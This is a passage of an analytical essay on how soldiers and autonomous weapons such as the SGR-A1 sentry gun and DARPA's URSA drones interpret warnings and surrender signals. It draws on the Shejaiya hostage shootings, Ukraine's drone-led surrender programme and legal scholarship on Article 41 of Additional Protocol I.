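1. On 10 December, soldiers found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, beside a Hamas member's identity card. They took it for an attempt to lure them into an ambush.
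2. The same day, troops in a gun battle heard someone inside a building shout "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They suspected a trap, and engineers thought the building might contain explosives. The troops withdrew and directed tank and helicopter fire at it. The hostages were inside and probably escaped after their captors died.
3. On 14 December, a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on another building. Nearby were blue barrels of a kind that soldiers had often seen around booby traps, so they suspected another one.
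4. On 15 December, three shirtless men came into view about 200 metres from that building, one of them waving a white cloth. A soldier opened fire and killed two. The third fled.
5. Commanders ordered their troops to hold fire. About 15 minutes later, the third man cried out in Hebrew for help and shouted that he was under fire. The battalion commander heard him, repeated the order and called to him to come out.
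6. The man came toward the soldiers. Two of them hadn't heard the order over the noise of a tank, and they killed him.

The troops later found a camera on an army dog that had died in the battle on 10 December. The camera had recorded the hostages' cries for help.

### Why the soldiers discounted the signals

The IDF's explanation is that its soldiers had faced many deceptions in the preceding days, including attempts to lure them into rigged buildings. A white cloth or a cry in Hebrew is very easy to fake, so it becomes weaker evidence once soldiers think the enemy is faking it.

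Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 10% chance that three approaching men are harmless, and that 90% of harmless men would wave a white cloth. If the soldier thinks only 10% of fighters would wave one, seeing the cloth should raise the estimated chance that the men are harmless to 50%. If the soldier thinks half of fighters would, the estimate should rise only to about 17%. Expecting deception therefore makes the cloth much weaker evidence, but even the suspicious soldier should think there is about a one-in-six chance that firing would kill three harmless people.

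A note, a voice inside a building or a painted sign could lure soldiers toward explosives, so refusing to enter was sensible. Fear of a trap was a much weaker justification for firing tanks at a building from which people were shouting "hostages", since the soldiers had already avoided any trap by withdrawing.

On 15 December the men were walking toward the soldiers, who did not need to move. But the first soldier to fire thought Hamas was trying to lure the troops into a trap, according to an IDF official cited by DW. The soldiers should have given more weight to the men's bare chests than to the cloth, because it is hard to hide an explosive vest without a shirt. Gunmen could still have been waiting behind the men, but the soldiers could have guarded against that by staying under cover.

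The IDF found that the first soldier had only a limited view of the hostages, so the cloth may have been partly or wholly hidden from him. If so, the first two deaths involved a missed signal as well as an expectation of deception.

Another cause was that the soldiers weren't expecting hostages on foot. *Initial IDF probe* (Fabian, 2023) reports that the army hadn't considered this possibility. Commanders knew there were hostages in Shejaiya and had taken steps to avoid bombing places where they might be. They had also prepared special forces to rescue hostages whom troops found inside buildings. Neither measure covered free hostages approaching ordinary infantry, as these three did.

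The messages might have been more persuasive if considered together. One sign mentioned three hostages, and three men appeared nearby the next day. After the inquiry, IDF chief of staff Herzi Halevi called for troops to report suspected signs of hostages to headquarters, and for headquarters to give troops more information about hostages.

### What the rules required

The rules of engagement should have protected the men. The Jerusalem Post reports that the soldiers clearly violated those rules by firing on people who posed no immediate danger and were waving a white flag. The IDF took no immediate action against the soldiers, citing the complex circumstances. Halevi found no malice but said the deaths were preventable.

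The procedure Halevi stated amounts to a default action for soldiers who face no immediate threat and haven't clearly identified an enemy. If they have the opportunity, they should take a moment to check before firing. He pointed out that this also protects soldiers from being shot by their own side. The rule only requires soldiers to keep watching while they find out what a white cloth means, even if they don't trust it. It would have worked even if the men had been fighters trying to surrender, whom the law also protects.

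The American rules gave less protection than the Israeli ones, because a soldier who sincerely and reasonably mistook a driver for a threat could shoot and still comply with them. The Israeli soldiers had a better rule for people who posed no immediate threat, but two of the three hostages were dead before anyone applied it.

Better signals would have helped many of the Iraqi drivers. A larger white flag might have helped the hostages if the first soldier couldn't see theirs, but not if he saw it and thought it was a trick. In that case he needed a way to test the signal from a safe distance, such as ordering the men to stop and turn around. The battalion commander did something similar when he answered the third man in Hebrew and told him to come out.

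The third man died because two soldiers didn't know the commander had decided to let him approach. A force with several autonomous weapons could make the same mistake if one weapon accepted a surrender and the others never received the message.

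## Machines that issue the challenge: the SGR-A1 sentry gun and DARPA's URSA programme

At Iraqi checkpoints, soldiers gave the warnings and judged how drivers responded. Two projects have automated part of that work. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly asks intruders for a password. URSA (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used drones and other sensors to warn people on city streets and record what they did next.

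### A gun that asks for a password

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 with Korea University to guard the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea. The gun has a daylight camera that can track targets up to 4 km away and an infrared camera that reaches 2 km at night, according to DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots*. Its pattern-recognition software distinguishes people from animals. It carries a machine gun and a 40 mm grenade launcher.

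Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in a specialist weapons database, describes how the gun issues its challenge. Its heat and motion detectors alert a command centre when they pick something up. The system treats anyone who enters the DMZ as an enemy, then tries to identify the person through voice recognition and an access code. Accounts usually list an alarm, rubber bullets and live fire as the responses to a wrong answer, but it is unclear how the gun or its operator would choose among them. We Are The Mighty's *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*, a jokey popular article, mentions only killing.

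Like an IFF code, a password can identify friends but can't distinguish among strangers. A South Korean patrol would know the password, but an infiltrator, a North Korean soldier trying to defect and a farmer who had strayed would not. Voice recognition also creates new ways for friends to fail, since a soldier may be hoarse or wounded, or may have forgotten that day's password.

Treating every entrant as an enemy reverses the presumption of civilian status. This is somewhat excusable in the DMZ, where few civilians have any reason to be and infiltrators have often tried to cross. But the advocacy group Article 36 objects to exemptions that shift the burden of proof onto civilians, and it warned in 2019 that clearing an area for an autonomous weapon could put that burden on anyone still there.

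Samsung Techwin suggested the system for airports, seaports and historic sites, according to IFSEC Insider's *Samsung Techwin's latest*. The article gives a price of about £200,000 for the SGR-1 itself. The company also thought major town centres might want the wider surveillance system. Nearly everyone in an airport is harmless, but hardly any of them would know a password.

### Whether it could fire without a human

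The SGR-A1 is an autonomous weapon only if it can attack without an operator's approval, and accounts conflict on whether it can. DMZ War calls it more a remotely operated weapon than a robot, but says its users could program it to engage anyone coming from the north automatically. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman said the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically.

Both accounts could be true if the gun was technically able to fire by itself but its software or the army's orders required an operator's approval. The army could then change that requirement without outsiders noticing.

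The South Korean army's operating rules would be the best evidence, but they do not appear to be public. The remaining sources are weaker and include SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*, which dates the first deployment to 2010 and leaves unclear whether any of the guns are still in use.

| Source, most reliable first | Useful for | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
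| Samsung Techwin's spokesman | What the gun could do in 2010 | The company was selling it |
| Military Periscope | The sequence of detection and challenge | Describes the design, not how the army used it |
| IFSEC Insider | The price and the sales pitch | Relays the company's marketing |
| DMZ War | Sensor ranges and weapons | Compiles other people's reports |
| SlashGear | The date of deployment | Relies on Stars and Stripes for it |
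| We Are The Mighty | Showing how the password story spread | Aims to entertain |

The SGR-A1's sensors and weapons are fairly well established, and the claim that it asks for a password is plausible. The evidence that South Korea ever let the gun fire on its own is poor.

### URSA's series of warnings

DARPA wanted URSA to find hostile people in cities before American troops met them. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) relays the agency's own example of how this might work:

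1. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing an intersection toward the base, away from the usual footpaths.
2. A drone delivers a warning over a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building.
3. Someone leaves by a different door. URSA confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone.
4. The second drone finds the person heading for a restricted area again. It sets off a flash-bang, a device that makes a loud noise and a bright flash, at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning.
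5. A third drone flies directly in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them. The person's gait and direction don't change.
6. URSA alerts a human supervisor, with a summary of the warnings and the person's responses.

Humans make the final decision about how to respond to a threat, as DARPA's *URSA* explains, so URSA is not an autonomous weapon. Philip Root, the army officer who managed the programme, planned to use autonomy while suspicion was low and involve people more as it rose, according to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). URSA's default action is therefore to ask a human, but that human depends on a summary written by software.

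DARPA consulted ethicists before it hired any contractors. One of the ethicists, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, was comfortable with automation that presents facts but less so with automation that makes judgements. The two are hard to separate here. Reporting that someone "ignored three warnings" includes a judgement, because the cameras show only that the person kept walking.

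The second step in DARPA's example is ambiguous too. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), Root suggested that a drone might advise people to go into the nearest building, so someone who ran into one would be following instructions. People may also run from the drone itself. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions* (2024) reports that people were more likely to run from a drone the faster it approached, and less likely to run from one shaped like a dog.

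Root wavered about what it means when people stay after a warning. He described giving noncombatants every chance to leave, after which "anyone left would then have hostile intent". Moments later he said that people who stayed outside might have a very good reason, might be deaf or might not have heard over the noise. The second view is clearly better. He suggested trying another method, such as a laser on the ground. He also said that angry suspects are often innocent people who resent being caught up in an investigation, so throwing a rock at a drone is weak evidence of hostility.

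### What came out of the tests

For the contractors' tests of URSA, the subcontractor Ravenswood Solutions screened 150 role players to act as hostile and harmless people and to react to the system's challenges. Ravenswood tracked them in real time and recorded who was playing which part, so the organisers could have counted every mistake the system made.

Kitware, a software company on a team led by the contractor SoarTech, reports that its team was the only one to advance to the second phase, with field tests planned from 2020 to the spring of 2022. In April 2023, American military police leaders watched a demonstration. Bennett, a colonel who was among them, wrote that they were "highly impressed".

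None of these accounts gives an error rate, and DARPA's programme page lists no results. The contractors had an interest in calling the work a success, and a demonstration can impress visitors without showing how often the system flags harmless people. Even a low error rate would need careful interpretation, because role players know the drone is part of an exercise and nobody will shoot them.

An Army Research Laboratory evaluation in July 2022 is more informative, though it didn't involve URSA. Three companies brought off-the-shelf systems to detect and respond to unknown people near a site. The laboratory concluded that such technology could handle limited surveillance and reconnaissance tasks, which are much less demanding than working out what a stranger intends.

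DARPA did at least choose sensible performance measures. In 2020 it invited proposals for NEED (Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality), a related project to be tested in URSA's experimental setting. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, the agency compares the system with an unaided human on sensitivity, the share of hostile people it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of harmless people it correctly leaves alone.

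### How much an ignored warning proves

Suppose that 2% of the people who approach a post are hostile, and that 80% of hostile people ignore a warning, as do 20% of everyone else. Of 1,000 people who approach:

- 20 are hostile, and 16 of them ignore the warning.
- 980 are harmless, and 196 of them ignore it.
- The chance that someone who ignores it is hostile is therefore 16 / (16 + 196), or about 7.5%.

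The ignored warning nearly quadruples the chance that the person is hostile, but about 12 in every 13 people who ignore it are still harmless. As with rifles in the herders' valley, that chance also depends on how common hostile people are. If half the people entering the DMZ were infiltrators, someone who ignored the warning would have an 80% chance of being hostile. A rule that works tolerably at the DMZ could therefore be disastrous in a town centre, even if the equipment performed equally well.

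The result also depends on whether people understand the warning. The table is based on the same 2% figure and on the assumption that 90% of people who don't understand a warning carry on, whatever their intentions.

| Who understands the warning | Hostile people who ignore it | Harmless people who ignore it | Chance that someone who ignores it is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
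| Half of each group | 85% | 55% | 3.1% |
| Nobody | 90% | 90% | 2.0% |
| Only the hostile people | 80% | 90% | 1.8% |

When nobody understands the language, an ignored warning provides no information, and the probability stays at 2%. In the last row, ignoring the warning is very slight evidence of innocence, which could happen if fighters had learned the foreign soldiers' commands and farmers had not. A weapon that kept using the 7.5% figure would overestimate the danger about fourfold.

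In the same interview, which Defense One republished from its sister site FCW, Root said a van that drives past several signs still might not be a target, but at some point it has "failed a number of tests". Repeated tests help identify hostile people if each failure is independent. With the original figures, the chance that someone is hostile rises to about 25% after they ignore two warnings and 57% after three.

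But a deaf person who misses the first shout will miss the next two for the same reason. Suppose 5% of harmless people can't respond to any warning, and the rest ignore each warning independently, so that 20% of all harmless people ignore any given one. The chance that someone who ignores three warnings is a threat is then only about 16%. Three ignored shouts are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem. URSA's switch from sound to light was an improvement, since a deaf person may see a laser dot, but it doesn't help someone who can't understand either signal.

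### People who cannot comply

*The risks of autonomous weapons* (Díaz Figueroa et al., 2022), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, describes many ways a disability could put someone at risk from such a weapon. Deaf people can't obey a spoken order. Blind people can't see a light, and colour-blind people may misread one. Someone with an intellectual impairment may find an order hard to understand or obey. A person with a psychosocial impairment may shout, freeze or move unexpectedly, which a weapon could register as a threat. Voice recognition, which the SGR-A1 reportedly uses, may reject people who speak unclearly or need longer to answer.

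Wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames change a person's height, speed and ability to react, so the person may not match what the software has learned to recognise as a harmless pedestrian. In a report on artificial intelligence that Díaz Figueroa and colleagues quote, Gerard Quinn, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, questioned whether AI-directed weapons could determine "whether an assistive device qualifies a person with disabilities as a threat". At a distance, a crutch is another long thin object, like the pipe or the rifle on the forest trail. A wheelchair user may hear a warning and try to obey it, but still look suspicious because the path to safety has steps.

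A young child may also not understand a drone's order to stand still, or may run to a parent instead of obeying it.

These groups are too large for a designer to treat as rare exceptions. About 16% of the world's population has a disability, and the share in areas of armed conflict may be 18–30%, according to Breitegger (2023), a legal adviser at the ICRC. Many of these people could hear and follow a warning, so the share who can't comply is smaller. More people will be unable to comply if a force uses only a loudspeaker than if it also uses lights and gestures.

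Human soldiers and police have made the same mistake. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch report that soldiers in Cameroon shot a 43-year-old man with hearing and intellectual impairments because he didn't answer their questions. They also describe Israeli police killing an autistic Palestinian man in Jerusalem, allegedly because he didn't respond as the officers expected.

A defender of autonomous weapons could use these cases to argue that machines need only do better than people. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues reject this, because courts can hold a biased soldier accountable, while responsibility for a machine's decision is harder to assign. Accountability matters, but if a machine reliably killed fewer deaf people than soldiers did, many deaf people might still reasonably prefer it. There is no evidence yet that any machine would do this, and a machine with a faulty rule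 would repeat the mistake wherever a force deployed it.

The article also argues that adding disabled people to training data probably wouldn't solve the problem, because disability doesn't divide into neat categories. This seems too pessimistic about wheelchairs, which software could learn to recognise from enough images. The argument is more persuasive about behaviour, because no collection of images can show whether a person who keeps walking is deaf, confused or planning an attack.

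### More information than none

The main argument for issuing challenges is that relying on observation alone is worse. DARPA stated in its call for NEED proposals that threats were too rare, and city life too complicated, for software to identify threats just by watching. A challenge at least produces new evidence. Root did not expect URSA to be right every time, but he thought it would be "better than the nothing we have now".

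The figures above support him, mostly because a challenge is much better at clearing the people who obey than at identifying attackers. Of the 1,000 people, 788 heed the warning, and only four of those are hostile. Their chance of being hostile falls from 2% to about 0.5%, so soldiers can pay more attention to everyone else.

Whether the extra information saves lives depends on what the soldiers would otherwise have done. The warning could save hundreds of harmless people if nervous soldiers would have shot at anyone who came close. But if they would have held fire until they saw a weapon, the warning leaves 196 harmless people looking more suspicious than before. The challenge can also cause the behaviour it measures. Root admitted that drones might end up "terrorizing the population", and frightened people's behaviour is harder to interpret.

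NEED was an attempt to find gentler tests. In an example from Route Fifty (2020), a person is loitering at a bus stop and may be watching a military site. The force parks an autonomous vehicle in their line of sight instead of sending a guard to question them. A spy may move to see around it, while someone waiting for a bus will probably stay seated. A deaf person, a child or a wheelchair user could pass this test without hearing or understanding anything. A spy who knew about the test could also pass it by sitting still.

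Designers could also count a good response in a person's favour but give silence no weight. In a city where 2% of people are hostile, this would discard little useful evidence, because an ignored warning raises the probability that someone is hostile only to 7.5%, and soldiers would need much better evidence before using force anyway. At a border where half the people are infiltrators, it would discard evidence that raises the probability to 80%. Commanders there would be reluctant to disregard that evidence, even though doing so would make a defector who doesn't know the password safer.

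## Surrendering to a machine

A soldier who doesn't know a sentry gun's password can still drop his rifle and raise his hands. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. According to the ICRC, soldiers qualify if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

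The protection begins as soon as a soldier surrenders and, as the Case Matrix Network explains, covers the time before the enemy takes the soldier into custody. It also covers anyone the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, so an attacker who misses an obvious surrender breaks the rule even if they made an honest mistake. Under Article 85, the attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew the person was out of the fight.

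### What a soldier has to do

Article 41 does not list the signals that count as surrender. The 1987 commentary on the treaty describes soldiers laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and states that a soldier caught by surprise may surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, surveyed military manuals and found wide agreement that dropping weapons and raising hands signal surrender, but not that a white flag does. Britain's manual states that the flag means only a wish to talk, but adds that individual soldiers in practice use it to surrender.

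Buchan proposes three questions for deciding whether a surrender counts:

1. Has the person done something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight?
2. Could the opposing force reasonably be expected to notice it in the circumstances?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority?

During the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades filled in trenches and buried Iraqi soldiers who had tried to surrender. After the war, this raised the question of what a force could notice. An official American report argued that a soldier who fights until the last moment takes the risk that nobody will see the surrender in time.

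That reasoning is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because its designers decide what it can detect. A weapon without a camera cannot see raised hands. If that excused an attack on someone surrendering, forces could reduce their legal duties by buying worse sensors. Buchan thinks a commander may have to use binoculars or night-vision goggles that are readily available. By the same logic, designers would have to consider sensors they could feasibly fit.

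Submission means obeying reasonable orders, such as orders to kneel or stand still. A weapon that accepts surrenders therefore needs a way to give orders and to tell whether people are obeying them.

### Why doubt doesn't protect a soldier

Article 41 has no equivalent of Article 50(1)'s presumption for a person who may or may not be surrendering, probably because an enemy soldier was already a lawful target before the doubt arose, while someone who might be a civilian may never have been one. A soldier who is fit to fight usually has to do something himself to stop being a lawful target. An American legal deskbook that Buchan quotes puts the burden on soldiers to make their intentions "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal". If any doubt were enough, troops could also stop an attack with a vague gesture and keep their rifles.

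Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker can't ignore signs of surrender that a reasonable person would understand. If the signs would be unclear even to a reasonable person, though, the law probably allows an attack on a known enemy soldier. A weapon programmed to do only what Article 41 requires could therefore fire on a soldier who has raised one arm.

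The presumption of civilian status still applies if the attacker doesn't know the person is a soldier. It applied to the three hostages in Shejaiya, for example, regardless of how the troops interpreted their white cloth.

### Attackers that cannot take prisoners

Even a clear surrender may fail if the attacker cannot take custody. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of their truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them. Buchan agrees with a scholar who called this advice "dogmatic and wrong".

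The Pentagon's manual partly supports the lawyer, since it requires that accepting the surrender be feasible. But *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), a guide from a Geneva research centre, argues that Article 41 contains no such condition. Soldiers who can't escort their prisoners must let them go unharmed, even if the prisoners may rejoin the enemy. On this view, a drone may not kill people just because it can't hold them prisoner.

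This is the better reading for autonomous weapons. Very few of them could take custody of anyone, so a strict feasibility condition would make surrender to them nearly impossible. But in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the concern that, under this reading, troops who know a machine can't capture them might surrender whenever one appears. If no human unit came to collect them, he thinks they could legitimately resume fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick.

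When people try to surrender to an aircraft, it can call in troops to capture them. In 1991 a US Navy drone was assessing damage from a battleship's guns on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, when Iraqi soldiers signalled to it that they wanted to surrender. Coalition troops landed and took them prisoner.

### Following a drone out of the war

Ukraine turned this into a procedure in 2022. Its "I Want to Live" project invites Russian soldiers to surrender, partly through drones that play recorded messages over loudspeakers. Jasutis and colleagues describe the instructions:

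1. The soldier contacts a hotline, whose staff record personal details and pass them to military units.
2. The soldier receives coordinates and goes there.
3. When a drone arrives, the soldier makes sure it is in view and raises both hands.
4. The drone's operator moves it up and down to accept the surrender.
5. The drone slowly leads the soldier to Ukrainian troops.
6. If the soldier loses sight of the drone, they wait for another and follow that.

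The up-and-down movement is valuable because without it, a soldier standing in the open cannot tell whether the operator has understood the raised hands or is lining up an attack.

The project's spokesperson reported 200 to 300 calls a day from September 2022, and more than 4,000 requests to surrender by 3 January 2023, including those sent by Telegram and other means. At 200 calls a day, the hotline would have received over 20,000 by then, so most callers apparently didn't ask to surrender. Jasutis and colleagues call the project a great success, but they don't say how many soldiers reached Ukrainian lines.

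Some soldiers have surrendered to drones without following the procedure. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone to spare him. The operators had been attacking the trench, but they dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he followed it to Ukrainian positions. The Ukrainian brigade said Russian forces fired on him along the way.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account, a robot carrying explosives blew up at a Russian dugout. As another approached, the survivors held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Drones then led them to Ukrainian lines.

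Human operators controlled the machines in both cases and did more than approve a classification. Near Bakhmut, they interpreted a plea, called off an attack and improvised a way to reply. Software that recognised only the signal in the published instructions might have missed the gestures and the cardboard.

The instructions also assume that a soldier can contact the hotline, reach the meeting point, raise both hands and walk. The last step includes a backup in case the drone disappears, but it doesn't help a soldier with a broken leg. A human operator can notice the injury and send for help, if anyone can safely get there. It's hard to tell how often operators have done this, because military units choose which surrenders to publicise and have little reason to release footage of failures.

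### Sparrow's case that surrender is hard to recognise

Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can tell military targets from civilian ones. He suggests a weapon might identify soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a weapon that can find soldiers this way still has to determine what they are doing, such as whether they have left cover, dropped their weapons and raised their hands.

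An autonomous weapon must also work out what soldiers mean by their signals. Sparrow argues that recognising a surrender requires recognising intentions, because signals vary between countries and types of unit. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and to make this so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. The weapon must then distinguish real intentions from fake ones, because some soldiers pretend to surrender.

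The part of the argument about perception is weaker than it was in 2015, when Sparrow wrote that the best computer vision systems could not reliably recognize objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light. Software can now detect raised arms in a clear view, though smoke, darkness and distance still cause trouble. The part about intentions has held up better, because a soldier with raised arms may be surrendering or luring a patrol forward. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article sympathetic to autonomous weapons, still lists the recognition of surrender among the critics' main objections.

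How reliably a weapon must recognise surrender depends on the standard it is held to, and Sparrow considers three without choosing between them. Suppose that 100 soldiers surrender, that ordinary troops in combat would recognise 70 of them, and that troops making every reasonable effort would recognise 90. A weapon would have to recognise 70 to match what soldiers actually do, 90 to match what we expect of them, and nearly all 100 to respect each person's right not to be attacked.

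The middle standard seems the most reasonable minimum. Troops who recognise only 70 may be exhausted, frightened or careless, and a designer working in peacetime has none of these excuses. But if the only alternative were ordinary troops, a weapon that recognised 80 would still save ten lives.

Sparrow also considers ways to avoid the problem. If a human has to approve every attack, the weapon doesn't need to recognise surrender, but it can't operate without a communications link to that person. Designers could instead restrict it to attacking people who are firing at that moment, since they clearly haven't surrendered. But its targets would soon learn to stop firing when it came near.

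His preferred solution is to use autonomous weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. A surrendering tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would impose a similar limit.

For weapons that can't recognise surrender, Sparrow distinguishes between a "tight leash" and a "long leash". A torpedo is on a tight leash, though it can take up to 40 minutes to reach a ship. If the ship surrenders after the launch, its destruction is a tragedy, but the person who fired checked the target and did nothing wrong. A weapon on a long leash, which might search a wide area for weeks, is different because nobody has checked whether the people it finds have surrendered.

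The law also forbids ordering that there be no survivors. A commander who releases a long-leash weapon gives no such order, but knows that people may be unable to surrender to it. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether commanders must protect the opportunity to surrender or only avoid deliberately denying it. Sparrow is undecided about long-leash weapons, though he thinks it would be intuitively wrong to launch one that might strike months later, regardless of whether its target had surrendered.

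His hesitation is justified for weapons that target infantry. A commander could estimate that only one in 1,000 people targeted will be surrendering, but the estimate does not protect that person. A soldier in the same place might have seen the person's raised hands.

### Whether a stronger attacker puts more people out of the fight

Sparrow asks whether machines can recognise people who are already protected. Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that machines may increase the number of people who qualify for protection. They argue that whether soldiers are "in the power" of an enemy depends on what each side can do to the other, so the same soldiers could be out of the fight against one attacker but not against another.

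Umbrello and Wood's main example is a tank brigade that meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no radio, and nothing they carry can damage a tank. They are healthy and haven't offered to surrender, but Umbrello and Wood consider them hors de combat because they can't affect the tanks. If coalition infantry were walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis would be lawful targets because they could shoot the infantry.

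The same applies to an autonomous Reaper drone that passes over an armed enemy company in the hills. Umbrello and Wood think the company is arguably hors de combat if the drone is on its way to another target, but not if it is protecting American commandos nearby. The tanks or the drone would not have to take anyone prisoner, only refrain from attacking, and the enemy soldiers would have to obey any order to disarm.

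Armies routinely bomb soldiers who can't hit back, which seems to contradict this. Umbrello and Wood reply that the test is whether soldiers are powerless, not merely defenceless. A platoon under air attack may have no defence against the aircraft but still be able to kill troops on the ground. They admit they have no direct answer to the case of a supply train far from the front, which an enemy may lawfully bomb. But they point out that the law isn't fully consistent either, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks.

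Umbrello and Wood's argument probably reads Article 41 too broadly. The company in the hills can't hurt the drone, but it could later ambush a patrol. American doctrine likewise allows attacks on retreating troops because they may regroup. Buchan finds no general duty to offer enemies a chance to surrender before attacking them, however badly outgunned they are. Umbrello and Wood themselves accept attacks on people who are in a position to harm others, so the extra protection would cover few people beyond isolated troops who can't reach anyone.

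The test would also be hard for a weapon to apply, because it would have to determine whether friendly troops or civilians were within the platoon's reach or were likely to be soon. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no fixed rule would work even for one type of weapon, so commanders must be able to change its targeting rules as conditions change.

A more modest version of their idea is convincing. An armoured machine with no troops nearby risks little by watching a possible surrender for another minute. An attacker in less danger should therefore reasonably be expected to notice more.

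### A wounded soldier who still holds a rifle

In a hypothetical case, an autonomous weapon on an armoured vehicle detects a soldier lying beside a track with both legs shattered and a rifle across his chest. The table shows how Article 41 would apply to him, first as most lawyers read it and then under the broader reading that Umbrello and Wood propose.

| The soldier's condition | Usual reading | Umbrello and Wood's reading |
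|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | Protected | Protected |
| Awake, but too weak to lift the rifle | Protected | Protected |
| Awake and able to aim, with only the armoured weapon in reach | Lawful target | Arguably protected unless he fires or tries to escape |
| Awake and able to aim, with enemy infantry in reach | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Calling out that he surrenders, but unable to raise his arms | Protected if the attacker should have understood | Protected if the attacker should have understood |

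Sparrow's example target profile would select the soldier in every row, because each row has a warm body beside a firearm. A better camera might detect blood or the angle of his legs, but it could hardly show whether he has the strength to pull the trigger. An unconscious man is out of the fight even if he is still holding his rifle.

Article 41 contains no presumption that he is protected if the weapon can't tell which row he is in. A human soldier might shout at him, watch his hands or approach from behind. A weapon could do some of this, but an unconscious man wouldn't respond to a spoken order.

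Allowing the weapon to attack only people who are firing would protect him in every row unless he fired. The weapon would then not fire on the soldier who is waiting for the infantry to come closer. That is a small drawback if the vehicle is alone. If it is escorting troops, its commander could keep them back until someone has checked the man.

### Signals designed for machines

A soldier could carry a beacon to signal surrender electronically. Sparrow imagines an internationally agreed radio signal and frequency that any autonomous weapon could detect. Aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could carry such beacons fairly easily, but he doubts that every infantry soldier would have one and thinks it wildly implausible that insurgents would.

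Some governments might also refuse to issue them. An army that shoots deserters is unlikely to give its troops a button for surrendering.

The Human Flag Association, a small humanitarian initiative based in Switzerland, has focused on the weapon instead. Its founder, Nardacci, argues in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026) that the ability to recognise surrender may be a way to comply with existing law, not merely an optional ethical feature. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, the association also submitted a working paper to the 2026 expert talks on autonomous weapons.

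Nardacci's paper lists functions that a weapon could have, such as recognising gestures and speech, pausing when someone may be surrendering, and passing unclear cases to a human, but it doesn't specify a flag or any other signal for surrender. In one of its scenarios, a surveillance drone detects a fighter with raised hands but has no category for surrender. It reports him as "still present in threat zone", and the human operator approves an attack without learning that his hands are raised.

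The pause is the most useful proposal because it would give people who may be surrendering the benefit of the doubt, which Article 41 does not. Nardacci also wants buyers to record why they left out surrender recognition if it was technically feasible, which would make it harder to avoid the duty by choosing a poor sensor.

Speed is the main difficulty. Nardacci points out that people need several tenths of a second to several seconds to judge whether to use lethal force, while some weapons complete an engagement within seconds. Software could recognise a surrender in time, but a human may not be able to review unclear cases unless the weapon waits. The paper includes no test results, so it doesn't show that such software works well enough. It also cites Article 28 of Additional Protocol I for commanders' responsibility, when the correct articles are 86 and 87.

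The ICRC's planned digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross and red crescent, would mark the computers and data of medical services and some humanitarian organisations as protected from cyberattack. An authority can certify a hospital in advance because its status usually lasts for years, but nobody can do that for a soldier who may have decided to surrender only seconds ago. The emblem might offer lessons on how to authenticate a signal, but it wouldn't protect a surrendering soldier.

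### False surrender

The ICRC classes feigned surrender as perfidy, a forbidden abuse of the enemy's trust. It still happens and endangers people who surrender honestly. After Iraqis pretended to surrender and ambushed US Marines at least twice in 2003, American soldiers became much more likely to shoot Iraqis who behaved unexpectedly while surrendering. During Sri Lanka's civil war, the army's chief said that Tamil Tiger rebels had hidden suicide bombers among surrendering fighters, and that few of his soldiers would therefore risk taking prisoners.

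Electronic surrender signals could make deception easier. A soldier who raises his hands has to expose himself, but one transmitter could imitate 100 surrender beacons from a safe distance. Encryption could show that a beacon is genuine, but not that its owner intends to stop fighting.

A force that risks only an unaccompanied robot can believe more of the people who surrender. Even troops who raise their hands only while a drone is overhead aren't shooting during that time, though they may resume once it leaves.

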